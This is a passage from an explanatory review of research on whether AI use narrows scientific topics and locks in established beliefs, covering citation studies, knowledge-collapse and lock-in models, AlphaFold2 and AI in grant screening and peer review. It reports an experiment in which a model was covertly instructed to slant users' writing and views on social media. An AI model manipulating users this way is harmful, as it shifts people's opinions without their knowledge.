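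A concentration like this can arise without anyone changing topic. If AI works best where data are plentiful, scientists who already study data-rich topics will take it up first, and AI papers will cluster there. Hao and colleagues found that AI was more common in topics whose papers often used words such as "data" and "dataset". The correlation was 0.24 before 2015 and 0.43 from 2023 onward. A topic's earlier citations and its funding made almost no difference to how common AI was.

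To test whether this explained the gap, they sorted topics into ten tiers by how often these words appeared and compared papers within each tier. The AI papers were still narrower, which suggests that differences in available data don't explain the whole gap. But word counts are a crude measure of how much data a topic has, and the check doesn't show what the AI users had worked on before.

### What the fall in engagement means

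The 22 per cent fall in "engagement" is also a difference between AI papers and others. Hao and colleagues took the papers that cited the same original work and counted how often they cited one another:

engagement = pairs in which one paper cites the other ÷ all possible pairs

If ten papers cite the same original paper, they form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20 per cent. A 22 per cent reduction in engagement would leave about seven such pairs.

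The researchers describe the papers around popular AI work as "lonely crowds", in which scientists do overlapping research without noticing one another. But the papers that cited an AI paper covered 3.46 per cent more ground than those that cited a non-AI paper. If a heart specialist and a geologist both cite a new method for analysing images, they have no reason to cite each other. Papers that cite the same AI work may therefore engage little with one another partly because a method has spread to distant subjects.

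As evidence of overlap, the researchers point out that the closest pairs of papers that did not cite each other were 77 per cent closer than the closest pairs that did. However, the sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so the closest of them would probably have been closer anyway.

### Most of the evidence predates language models

Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers, or 12 per cent, appeared in 2023 or later. Across the whole period, the most common AI methods included neural networks that recognise images and two older techniques: support vector machines, which sort data, and principal component analysis, which simplifies it. Hao and colleagues repeated most of their analysis on the papers from 2023 onwards and got results in the same direction, but they call this later analysis preliminary.

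The study's method would also miss a biologist who asks a chatbot for a hypothesis but doesn't mention the chatbot in the abstract. The study is therefore good evidence that using AI as a research method is associated with narrower topics, but weak evidence about whether chatbots steer scientists towards established ideas.

Research can cover fewer topics without each paper becoming less original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI scored higher on novelty, including how unusually they combined earlier knowledge, although the result depended on how the researchers used AI.

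The harm done by narrowing is also uncertain. When Hao and colleagues compared 252 subfields, breadth had almost no correlation with either citations or a measure of how far papers displace earlier work. They conclude that variety does no harm, but narrower subfields also did no worse on the same measures.

### More papers and more varied references

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied language models directly. It used 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other subjects), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

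To estimate which later abstracts had AI help, the researchers compared the words in abstracts from before 2023 with the words GPT-3.5 used when it rewrote them. They counted authors as adopters from their first paper with an abstract flagged this way, and compared them with similar non-adopters before and after that date.

AI adoption was associated with a rise in scientists' output of 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. The rise was largest for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89 per cent depending on the site, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The most likely reason for the difference is that AI helps with writing in English.

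The size of these gains is uncertain because the study could count an author as an adopter only once they posted a paper. People post papers when they are productive, so the recorded start of adoption will often fall in a busy period that AI did not cause. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't identify a causal effect.

To assess quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

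This shows that polished prose is no longer a sign of good research, but not that the average paper got worse. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, estimates that AI-assisted writing was associated with about half an extra paper per researcher in 2025 and a 1 per cent gain in the ranking of the journals that published them.

Losing writing quality as a signal could still hurt unorthodox researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely more on the author's reputation and institution. That would make it harder for an outsider with a good idea to get their paper read. The physicists who told Collins how they recognise a fringe paper already relied on reputation and institution.

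The references in adopters' papers became more varied. Adopters were 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months younger and had 2 per cent fewer citations. This is surprising because GPT-4o recommended mostly famous papers when Algaba and colleagues asked it to suggest references from memory.

Search may explain the difference. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared arXiv visits from Bing and Google before and after the change. Visitors from Bing began to open books 26 per cent more often, relative to visitors from Google, and also opened newer and less-cited papers. The comparison with Google accounts for changes that affected everyone's reading, but not for the effect of people switching to Bing to try the chatbot.

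However, varied references do not show that research questions are varied, because a hundred papers can test the same hypothesis and each cite a different set of books.

The link between AI use and citing more fields may also be weakening. In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) followed the same authors within the same fields through about two million papers from 2021 to 2024. When an author's writing looked more like AI text, the references tended to come from more fields, but this association weakened by almost two-thirds between 2022 and 2024.

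Over the same period, AI-like writing became associated with higher scores for "disruption", which Yan and Ni calculated as

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, and B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references. If seven of ten later papers cite only the new paper and the other three also cite its references, it scores 0.4. Yan and Ni's result seems to conflict with that of Hao and colleagues, who found that AI papers were less disruptive. But Hao and colleagues studied AI methods over four decades, while Yan and Ni studied AI-like prose over four years. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a paper overturned earlier work, because later authors may have stopped citing the older sources for other reasons.

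### Whole fields before and after 2022

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Ron Bekkerman and colleagues asked whether existing trends changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences, and did not try to identify AI users.

The researchers counted how often each paper used terms that appear as titles or section headings in Wikipedia. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between pairs of papers, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. They measured a field's topic diversity as the average distance over 100,000 random pairs for each year. To check for a change in the trend, they fitted a line whose slope could change in 2022.

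Diversity barely changed in mathematics and physics. Computer science became less diverse throughout the decade, but the decline slowed after 2022, from about 0.0019 a year to 0.0011. The field was converging on AI as a subject. "Large language models" was not among its thousand most common terms in 2015 and ranked 21st in 2025, while "deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st. So AI seems to have made computer science narrower, mainly because so many computer scientists now study it.

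Papers in health and life sciences seemed to be growing less diverse, much faster after 2022, but much of the growing similarity came from standard wording about licences, competing interests and data availability. A paper on malaria and a paper on hip replacements will look more alike if their journals start to require the same ethics statement. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such terms, most of the decline in diversity disappeared.

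The terms the researchers removed also include "datasets", "data collection" and "statistical analysis", which can describe the research itself. If AI had drawn biomedical scientists towards data-rich topics, removing these terms could have hidden some of the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that some of the removed terms also appear in ordinary research text, but they think the remaining decline came from standard wording they had missed.

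In the health sciences, the remaining data favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about seven to one, but that evidence disappeared when the researchers left out 2025. The result for the life sciences was inconclusive. With only three years of data after 2022, the study can't rule out a change that has just begun.

The measure can also make a large change look tiny. Bekkerman and colleagues call the shifts in slope imperceptible, at about 0.06 per cent of a typical distance of 0.98. In a hypothetical field with 100 equally popular topics, two papers have a distance of 0.5 if they share a topic and 1 if they don't. A random pair shares a topic 1 per cent of the time, so the average distance is 0.995. If half the topics disappear, random pairs share a topic 2 per cent of the time and the average falls to 0.99, a drop of only half a per cent. Real fields are less tidy, but a small change in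 average distance does not prove that breadth has changed little.

### More passages that repeat recent work

The results of a search for repeated passages are less reassuring. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, took 300 papers a year from each of eight fields, including chemistry, medicine and psychology, for 2015 to 2025. They divided the papers into 160-word passages and searched 3,000 papers from the previous five years for passages with a similar meaning. They always searched the same number of earlier papers, so the growth of the literature could not produce more matches.

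From 2015 to 2020, about 0.43 per cent of a paper's text resembled a passage in the earlier sample. By 2025 the figure was 1.34 per cent, and a quarter of papers had at least one match. The later paper cited the earlier one in only about 5 per cent of cases. A language model classified 139 pairs of matching passages in 2025 as making essentially the same scientific claim, compared with about 26 a year before 2021.

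The rise in repeated text and the flat trends in average distance could both be right. The average distance between random papers mostly reflects pairs with almost nothing in common, so it would hardly change if a small number of passages began to repeat recent work. In a second database, the share of repeated text roughly doubled instead of tripling, which supports the direction of the change more than its exact size.

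But the best estimate of when the rise began is 2021, before ChatGPT. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that language models may have sped up a convergence already under way, and they don't claim to have found its cause. Their main measure is also based on passages of text, so it can rise when scientists describe different discoveries in similar ways.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What counts as AI use | Comparison | Result |
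|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | An AI method, judged from title and abstract | AI papers with other papers | AI papers cover less ground |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | An AI method reported in the abstract | AI papers with other papers | AI papers crowd into fewer topics |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | An abstract that reads like AI text | Adopters with similar non-adopters, over time | More papers and more varied references |
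| Bekkerman and colleagues | Not measured | Each year with earlier years | Few breaks in trend |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Not measured | Each year with earlier years | More passages resemble recent work |

Hao and colleagues would count a chemist who trained a neural network in 2018 and wrote the paper unaided as an AI user, but Kusumegi and colleagues would not. A chemist who did ordinary experiments in 2024 and polished the abstract with ChatGPT would count only for Kusumegi and colleagues. One group's research could therefore be narrow even if the other's was not.

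Researchers who rely on abstracts also miss many AI users. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked about 348,000 papers in *PLOS ONE* and found AI methods in 7.6 per cent of the full texts but only 2.1 per cent of the abstracts. The missed users are counted as non-users, which usually makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

Comparing AI users with non-users can also give a different result from comparing the same field across years. If 5 per cent of papers use AI and those papers are 5 per cent narrower than the rest, the field's average will change by only about a quarter of a per cent, which is hard to see in a trend line. A comparison of users with non-users can detect such a gap, but it can't separate the effect of AI from differences in who uses it and on what topics.

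Comparing years avoids that problem, but much else changed in science around 2022, so AI may not explain the differences. This makes it hard to interpret the fall in null statements that Bao and colleagues found across 39 million abstracts. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) reports a change that differed between language regions. That change is also hard to interpret because the researchers had no direct measure of who used AI.

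### What would show that AI was the cause

The clearest test would be an experiment in which researchers recruited many groups of scientists, recorded everyone's research topics, and randomly chose which groups got an AI system. A few years later, they would compare the range of topics in the two sets of groups. They would have to assign whole groups rather than individuals because scientists influence their colleagues. They would also have to pool the projects in each set before measuring breadth, because scientists could all move to topics that were new to them and still end up on the same one.

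Nobody has yet run an experiment that randomly assigns scientists to work with or without AI for years. Such an experiment is getting harder to run, since few scientists would now agree to go without AI for that long. Researchers could still randomly assign different kinds of AI help, such as a system that suggests one hypothesis and a system that suggests ten.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) shows that large experiments with working scientists are possible. The researchers randomly chose who would receive AI feedback on a manuscript and found that the feedback led to substantial revisions and more use of AI afterwards, but they did not measure the breadth of topics. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) uses a weighted mix of other subjects to estimate how many papers mathematics would have produced in 2026 without its surge in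 AI use. It does not measure the breadth of topics either.

The best causal evidence on research direction comes from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2021, biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost at once. They had not chosen the date, and the predictions were more useful for some proteins than for others, so economists could compare how research on the two groups changed after the release.

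Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins that already had one. AI therefore seems to have drawn biologists towards neglected proteins, though Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug development. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release.

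Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied the same event and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that AlphaFold2 moved experiments closer to existing knowledge. They compared proteins by the quality of AlphaFold2's predictions. Where usable predictions covered the whole protein, laboratories deposited 41 per cent more experimental structures, and 64 per cent more follow-up structures for proteins already studied.

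The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Hill and Stein looked at research that uses protein structures, while Mohnen and Gans looked at the experiments that determine them. If AlphaFold2 has predicted the shape of an obscure protein, a laboratory may no longer need to work it out, and other biologists can start to study what the protein does. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Sun and colleagues also counted experimental structures and found that attention to novel proteins had not declined.

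The comparison between AlphaFold2 and chatbots is also limited, because AlphaFold2 gave biologists information about proteins that few people had studied, and the biologists decided what to do with it. A language model that suggests the research question could affect the range of topics quite differently.

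## Could AI use keep current beliefs in place?

Published papers give mixed evidence on whether AI has narrowed research so far, but even a small effect could compound. Developers train models on people's writing, people adopt some of the ideas in the models' output, and developers then train new models on what those people write. If each cycle favours the established view a little more, AI use could keep a belief in place after the evidence for it has weakened.

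### How the loop would work

1. Developers train a model on what people have written and on how people rate its answers.
2. The model gives the established view more often than its training text does.
3. People adopt some of what the model tells them.
4. They write it down, and some AI-written text goes straight onto the web.
5. Developers train the next model on the new text, or a search tool retrieves it for a current model.

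A model that reproduced the balance of its training text exactly would leave opinion where it was. To entrench a view, the loop has to add something on each pass, and sharpening could do that. Suppose 10 per cent of the texts on a question support a minority view, and sharpening with γ = 2 cuts its share of a model's answers to 1.2 per cent. If a fifth of the next batch of texts repeat the model's answers and the rest keep the old mix, the minority view's share becomes

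0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1.2% = 8.2%

If each new model learns from the latest batch, and the people who write the other four fifths take their views from the previous batch, the minority view's share falls to about 4.5 per cent after four rounds. If those people instead keep reaching the minority view independently 10 per cent of the time, its share settles at about 8.2 per cent. The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on whether people keep forming their own views.

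Researchers have good evidence for the first two steps. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) adds to the earlier findings on sharpening, reporting that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. For the fourth step, *Model Collapse* (The AI Downside, 2026) cites a Pew finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI writing.

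That share does not reliably show where the ideas on those pages came from. Someone may use AI to polish a page whose ideas are entirely their own. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a writer can also ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write the article unaided. An AI detector would not flag that article, even though it spreads the model's answer. The paper also describes a version of the loop that needs no retraining, in which a model's answers become more alike when its search tool retrieves documents that the model wrote.

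Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. The evidence that they join up into a loop is much thinner.

### What people take from an AI assistant

Experiments with biased AI assistants give the clearest evidence that a writing tool can change people's opinions. Liu Xia describes one by Mor Naaman of Cornell University, in which the researchers secretly instructed a model to be positive or negative about social media, and this changed what people wrote with it. Surveys weeks later still showed an influence on people's views of social media, and even of subjects such as the death penalty.

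People can therefore absorb a view from a tool without asking for it, and the loop depends on this. But the researchers chose the tool's slant, so the experiment does not show that ordinary assistants push people towards the established view. The same method might spread an unorthodox view just as well.

In a second experiment that Liu describes, people in India and the United States wrote with AI autocomplete. Writing became more alike within each country, and the Indian participants' wording sounded more American. The tool reduced Indian traditions such as Diwali to generic descriptions. In this experiment, the shift towards a dominant culture seems to have come from the model itself.

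The broadest evidence on variety is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies of creative work that people made with AI. It found that AI use made different people's work slightly more similar. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unassisted work about 59 per cent of the time.

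Publication bias did not explain the result. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the result also held in real-world quasi-experiments. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare it to fixation, in which seeing an example limits what people think of next.

The effect is real but small, and similar creative work does not imply shared beliefs. The effect may also depend on how the tool behaves. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), people received plot ideas from AI personas that differed from one another. Those who saw one plot produced more varied work than people without AI, while those who saw five did not differ significantly from people without AI. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that AI help does not always make people's work more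 similar.

### The study behind the "vicious cycle" reports

In October 2026, news reports, including Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026), warned that a "vicious cycle" could lead to a global collapse of knowledge. The reports drew on a study by Wright, Masud and colleagues, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which the University of Copenhagen had publicised the week before in a press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

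The study measured how varied models' answers are. It did not measure a cycle. Wright and colleagues put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop, to 27 models. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, it scores 4. If one of the four takes up 70 per cent of its output and the others 10 per cent each, it scores about 2.6.

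Every model scored lower for diversity than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 and the search results averaged 3,110, which makes GPT-5 about 15.7 per cent less diverse than search. The university announced that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google, but 18.7 per cent is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5.

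A higher diversity score is not always better, because false claims also raise it. Wright and colleagues accept that their measure needs to be read alongside accuracy and relevance. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so the comparison better reflects what a whole population sees than what one reader learns.

The study also found that variety increased across models released between late 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families, with Qwen the exception. If the loop were already strong, variety should have fallen. A weak loop could still exist, since developers changed many other things in those years.

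Giving models search results also made their answers much more varied, raising the estimated average from about 940 to about 1,600. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written pages come to dominate the results.

### When cheap answers leave out the rare ones

Wright and colleagues take the term "knowledge collapse" from Andrew Peterson, who built a formal model of how it might happen. The model represents knowledge as a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn in the traditional way, to learn more easily from AI, or not to learn at all.

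People who learn in the traditional way draw ideas from the whole curve. The AI offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which on a normal curve would leave out about 45 per cent of them. The latest 100 draws make up public knowledge. People earn more when their idea brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, and they use past rewards to judge which way of learning is worth the cost. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that current public knowledge is all there is.

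Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the true curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI answers cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half the price.

The collapse depends on several of the assumptions. It almost disappears if the AI covers ideas within two standard deviations of the centre. It is milder if people quickly notice that neglected ideas have become more valuable. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails, but the loss doesn't keep growing.

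The sharp cutoff is the least realistic part, since a real model can usually describe a rare view if asked. But a student who has never heard of the view won't know to ask, and Peterson's new generations capture that problem well.

AI could also erode knowledge even if its answers omit nothing. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents an economic model in which people who work out a problem for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. In the model, good AI advice on each person's problem removes the reason to make that effort, so shared knowledge shrinks. According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI leaves people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. If shared knowledge falls below a critical threshold, learning and knowledge can decline together.

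*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects to popular accounts that present this collapse as mathematically certain. In the model, it happens only if AI is accurate enough and people respond by sharply cutting their own effort. With other parameter values, capable AI and a healthy stock of shared knowledge can coexist.

### When an echo outweighs the evidence

Peterson's AI draws from a fixed range within each generation and doesn't learn directly from its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models influence in both directions between people and an AI. In its example, people estimate an unknown quantity by taking noisy measurements and consulting an AI, which pools their estimates to form its own. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

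Qiu and colleagues proved that the group settles on a wrong value if

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2, so the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. We can express confidence as the number of measurements that would justify it. If we simplify the model slightly so that the AI and the people take turns, one round goes like this.

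1. Each person takes one measurement and has a confidence of 1.
2. The AI pools the 100 estimates and reports a result with a confidence of 100 × 1 × 0.2 = 20.
3. Each person takes a second measurement and adds the AI's report. Their confidence is now 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 6.

After a second round, confidence is 27. After five, each person is as confident as 1,818 measurements would justify, though the whole group has taken only 600. The first measurements now account for 75 per cent of what each person believes and the newest for less than 0.1 per cent, so new evidence can hardly change anyone's mind. If both weights were 0.05, the product would be 0.25, so the echo would shrink on each pass and new measurements would gradually correct the early errors.

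The theorem counts any value except the exact truth as false, which makes it sound more alarming than it is. In this example, the early errors of 100 people mostly cancel out, and the group would typically end up wrong by about 8 per cent of the error in a single measurement. A shared mistake would be much more dangerous because it would not cancel out. Physicists in 1780, for example, had all learned that light was made of particles. The model leaves out shared mistakes, which are the errors that matter most for paradigms.

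The weights may not stay fixed, either. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. They also mention forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities models gain from sources other than people. For example, a model that learns from a proof checker receives evidence that nobody's opinion has influenced.

### Simulated believers and real conversations

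Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with 100 simulated people, each played by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each started with an opinion taken from an online debate forum, on subjects such as population decline. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions and summarized them. The group converged on all four subjects, usually on an extreme position. On one subject, opinions were split between two camps at the start and tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

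The simulation shows that such a loop can produce convergence, but its setup favoured that result. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The same model played every part, so its tendencies may explain some of the convergence. Real people have different backgrounds and learn from sources other than chatbots.

The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, this variety should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

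Variety fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. The evidence supported the second prediction better. At all three version changes the researchers could examine, the trend in variety turned downward, although one of the three results depended on the choice of measure. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures pointed downward after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

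Something other than a loop could explain these drops. A new version may be better at some tasks, and people may bring it a narrower set of requests. The data also show which ideas people typed, not which they believed, and they don't show that users' beliefs were false or became harder to change. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

### How many different models would be enough

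If many developers trained different models, each model could correct some of the others' errors. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this on a small scale. They divided a set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers mixed, divided again and used for the next round of training. They repeated this ten times.

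They judged each group by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on real Wikipedia articles. The total amount of training text stayed the same, so each model in the group of sixteen trained on a sixteenth of it. A single model therefore did best at first, but it deteriorated quickly as it trained on its own output. The group of sixteen started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best, and with larger models (350 million parameters instead of 125 million), the group of sixteen did.

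Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text it could have written itself, while another model's output may contain something it lacks. But commercial models are trained on much the same web pages, so one model's output may add little to what another has already learned. This fits the earlier finding that users who try a second chatbot often get a similar answer.

The experiment supports the view that several different models hold up better than one when they learn mostly from model-written text. Neither four nor sixteen is a target for the real world, because even the larger models were tiny by current standards and the best number kept rising as the experiment went on. The experiment also relied on perplexity, which measures how well models predict ordinary articles, so a group could score well and still lose a minority view that appears in very few of those articles.

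### What works against the loop

Fresh human text is the best-studied protection against the loss of rare cases. *Simulating 'tail Collapse' in R* shows why this loss happens when a model learns only from its predecessor. If we draw numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them and repeat, the curve gradually narrows to a point. The same page adds that nobody trains real models this way. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) proves, for a simplified model, that even a small amount of clean data reduces the damage. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports newer research with similar results. In Hodel and West's experiment, replacing 10 per cent of the model-written text with real articles in each round helped the single model most, but several models still did better over the long run.

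These results concern the quality of models, and they rest on the assumption that human text is independent of AI. But a person who restates a chatbot's view in their own words produces human text that adds no independent opinion. Even if developers filtered out every AI-written page, chatbots' views would still enter the training data through what people write.

People also like to be different, which Liu says is part of why culture resists uniformity. Scientists have a professional reason to be different, because they get credit for being first. As in Peterson's model, a neglected idea becomes more rewarding for whoever picks it up. But the scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, so this motive may be weaker than it sounds.

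AI also makes it easier to try ideas that most people expect to fail, as it did in the search for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Ghafouri (2025) argues in *The Variance Paradox* that uniformity itself can help. When AI puts the work of different fields into the same plain language, ideas can move between them more easily and combine in new ways. Ghafouri predicts that variety will fall at first and then recover, but only if people treat AI output as raw material rather than simply accepting it. This is still a prediction, and the recovery depends on the independence that the loop would weaken.

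Science also held on to mistaken or limiting ideas long before AI. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) compares science to a walker who always takes the steepest way down and ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. Scientists favour explanations that come naturally to them and the mathematics they already know. Journals, funders and graduate schools then reward work that continues in the same direction.

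One of Mabrok's cases concerns how wings produce lift. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory based on circulating air as early as 1894. Cambridge's mathematical physicists dismissed it, partly because Lanchester lacked elite credentials and partly because they preferred exact solutions to useful approximations. Engineers in Göttingen, who were trained differently, successfully developed similar ideas, and the British eventually accepted them.

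The case shows that beliefs can become entrenched without AI, so a belief that survives among scientists who use chatbots might have survived anyway. But the circulation theory did well because a second community with different habits took it up. If physicists in both places had relied on the same assistant, they might have had the same objection to the theory.

### What would show entrenchment outside a simulation

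To establish that AI use keeps current beliefs in place, researchers would have to show that it makes people slower to give up an established view when the evidence goes against it. A fall in the variety of views would not be enough, because a field also becomes more uniform when it finds the right answer.

Researchers could choose a question on which new evidence is about to appear, such as whether a common treatment works when a large clinical trial of it is close to reporting. They would record what several groups of doctors believed and randomly vary the AI help each group received. After the trial, every group would see the same results. If groups with ordinary assistants changed their minds more slowly than groups without AI, and the gap was still there months later, that would be direct evidence that AI use holds beliefs in place. If the groups with assistants changed their minds faster,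 that would count against the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues suggest running such experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. They add that companies with their own chatbots could run larger experiments.

To test the whole loop, researchers would also need to measure the effect on the next model. They could train one copy of a model on what the AI-assisted groups wrote and another on what the unassisted groups wrote, then give the two copies to new participants. The loop would be real if the first copy favoured the old view more strongly than the second, its users did too, and the difference grew when the researchers repeated the process. A difference that shrank each time would correspond to the case below Qiu and colleagues' threshold, in which the feedback fades and beliefs come to reflect new evidence.

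## When should an institution want an AI system to follow the consensus?

Funders, conferences and public bodies are deciding how far to rely on AI, although nobody has yet run the experiments that would show whether it keeps current beliefs in place. A system that follows the consensus suits some of their purposes but could do harm if used for others.

### Where institutions already use AI

CRANE, an academic cybersecurity network supported by Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), offered grants for pilot projects of up to £50,000 each, from a total of up to £580,000 (CRANE, 2026). Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI "triage" tool had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them. Academics objected, and ten days later Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals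 rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the review.

Other funders are considering similar tools because they receive more applications than they can read. In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to its grant assessment, including AI-assisted assessment. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) quotes UKRI's commitment to "maintaining the centrality of human judgement". That month, more than 40 research organisations met in Brussels to discuss the problem. According to Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI*, funders are exploring experimental measures, including AI screening and lotteries.

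Little has been published on how well AI screening works. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six openly available models score 2,267 British grant applications. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Its average correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final panels was 0.14, much lower than the 0.38 between panellists. Yusuf suggests that such scores might help identify the weakest proposals early but are too inaccurate to replace the panel.

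The number of proposals a funder rejects this way matters, as a rough calculation shows. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.26, a model that rejected the lower half of the proposals would reject about 41 per cent of those in the reviewers' upper half, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. If the model rejected only the lowest tenth, it would reject about 6 per cent of the reviewers' upper half. CRANE's tool may have been much better than this, and a proposal that reviewers like isn't always a good one.

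The largest documented use of AI in peer review was more cautious. AAAI, a major AI conference, received over 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap for spotting technical errors.

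The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. When the researchers inserted errors into papers to test the system, it caught 76 per cent of the correctness errors but only 45 per cent of the significance errors. One possible reason is that the prompt for judging significance limited the model to citing published work from relevant venues. This keeps out unreliable sources, but it could also exclude earlier work on an idea if those venues had rejected that work.

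Reviewers may use AI even when an institution forbids it. In 2026, a group of reviewers for ICML, another AI conference, explicitly agreed not to use language models. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers caught 506 of them using language models anyway, in 795 reviews, and rejected 497 submissions as a penalty.

The evidence on research assessment comes from tests. In one, ChatGPT gave sociology articles lower marks when told to oppose their school of thought. Like funders, hospitals that offer patients a chatbot and ministries that use a model to summarise evidence must decide whether the system should follow the consensus, but a patient or a minister may act on the answer the same day.

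### The case for deference

A patient who asks a health service's chatbot about a drug usually can't tell a good dissenting argument from a bad one. If the chatbot recommends an unorthodox treatment, the patient has to take it on trust, and most unorthodox treatments don't work.

Even a model that was fairly good at judging dissent would often mislead people. Suppose that 2 in every 100 dissenting claims in a field are right. A model that recognises 80 per cent of the right ones and wrongly endorses 10 per cent of the others would endorse about 11 claims in every 100, of which only about one in seven would be right. Those endorsements might still be useful to a researcher who can test them in a laboratory, but not to a patient.

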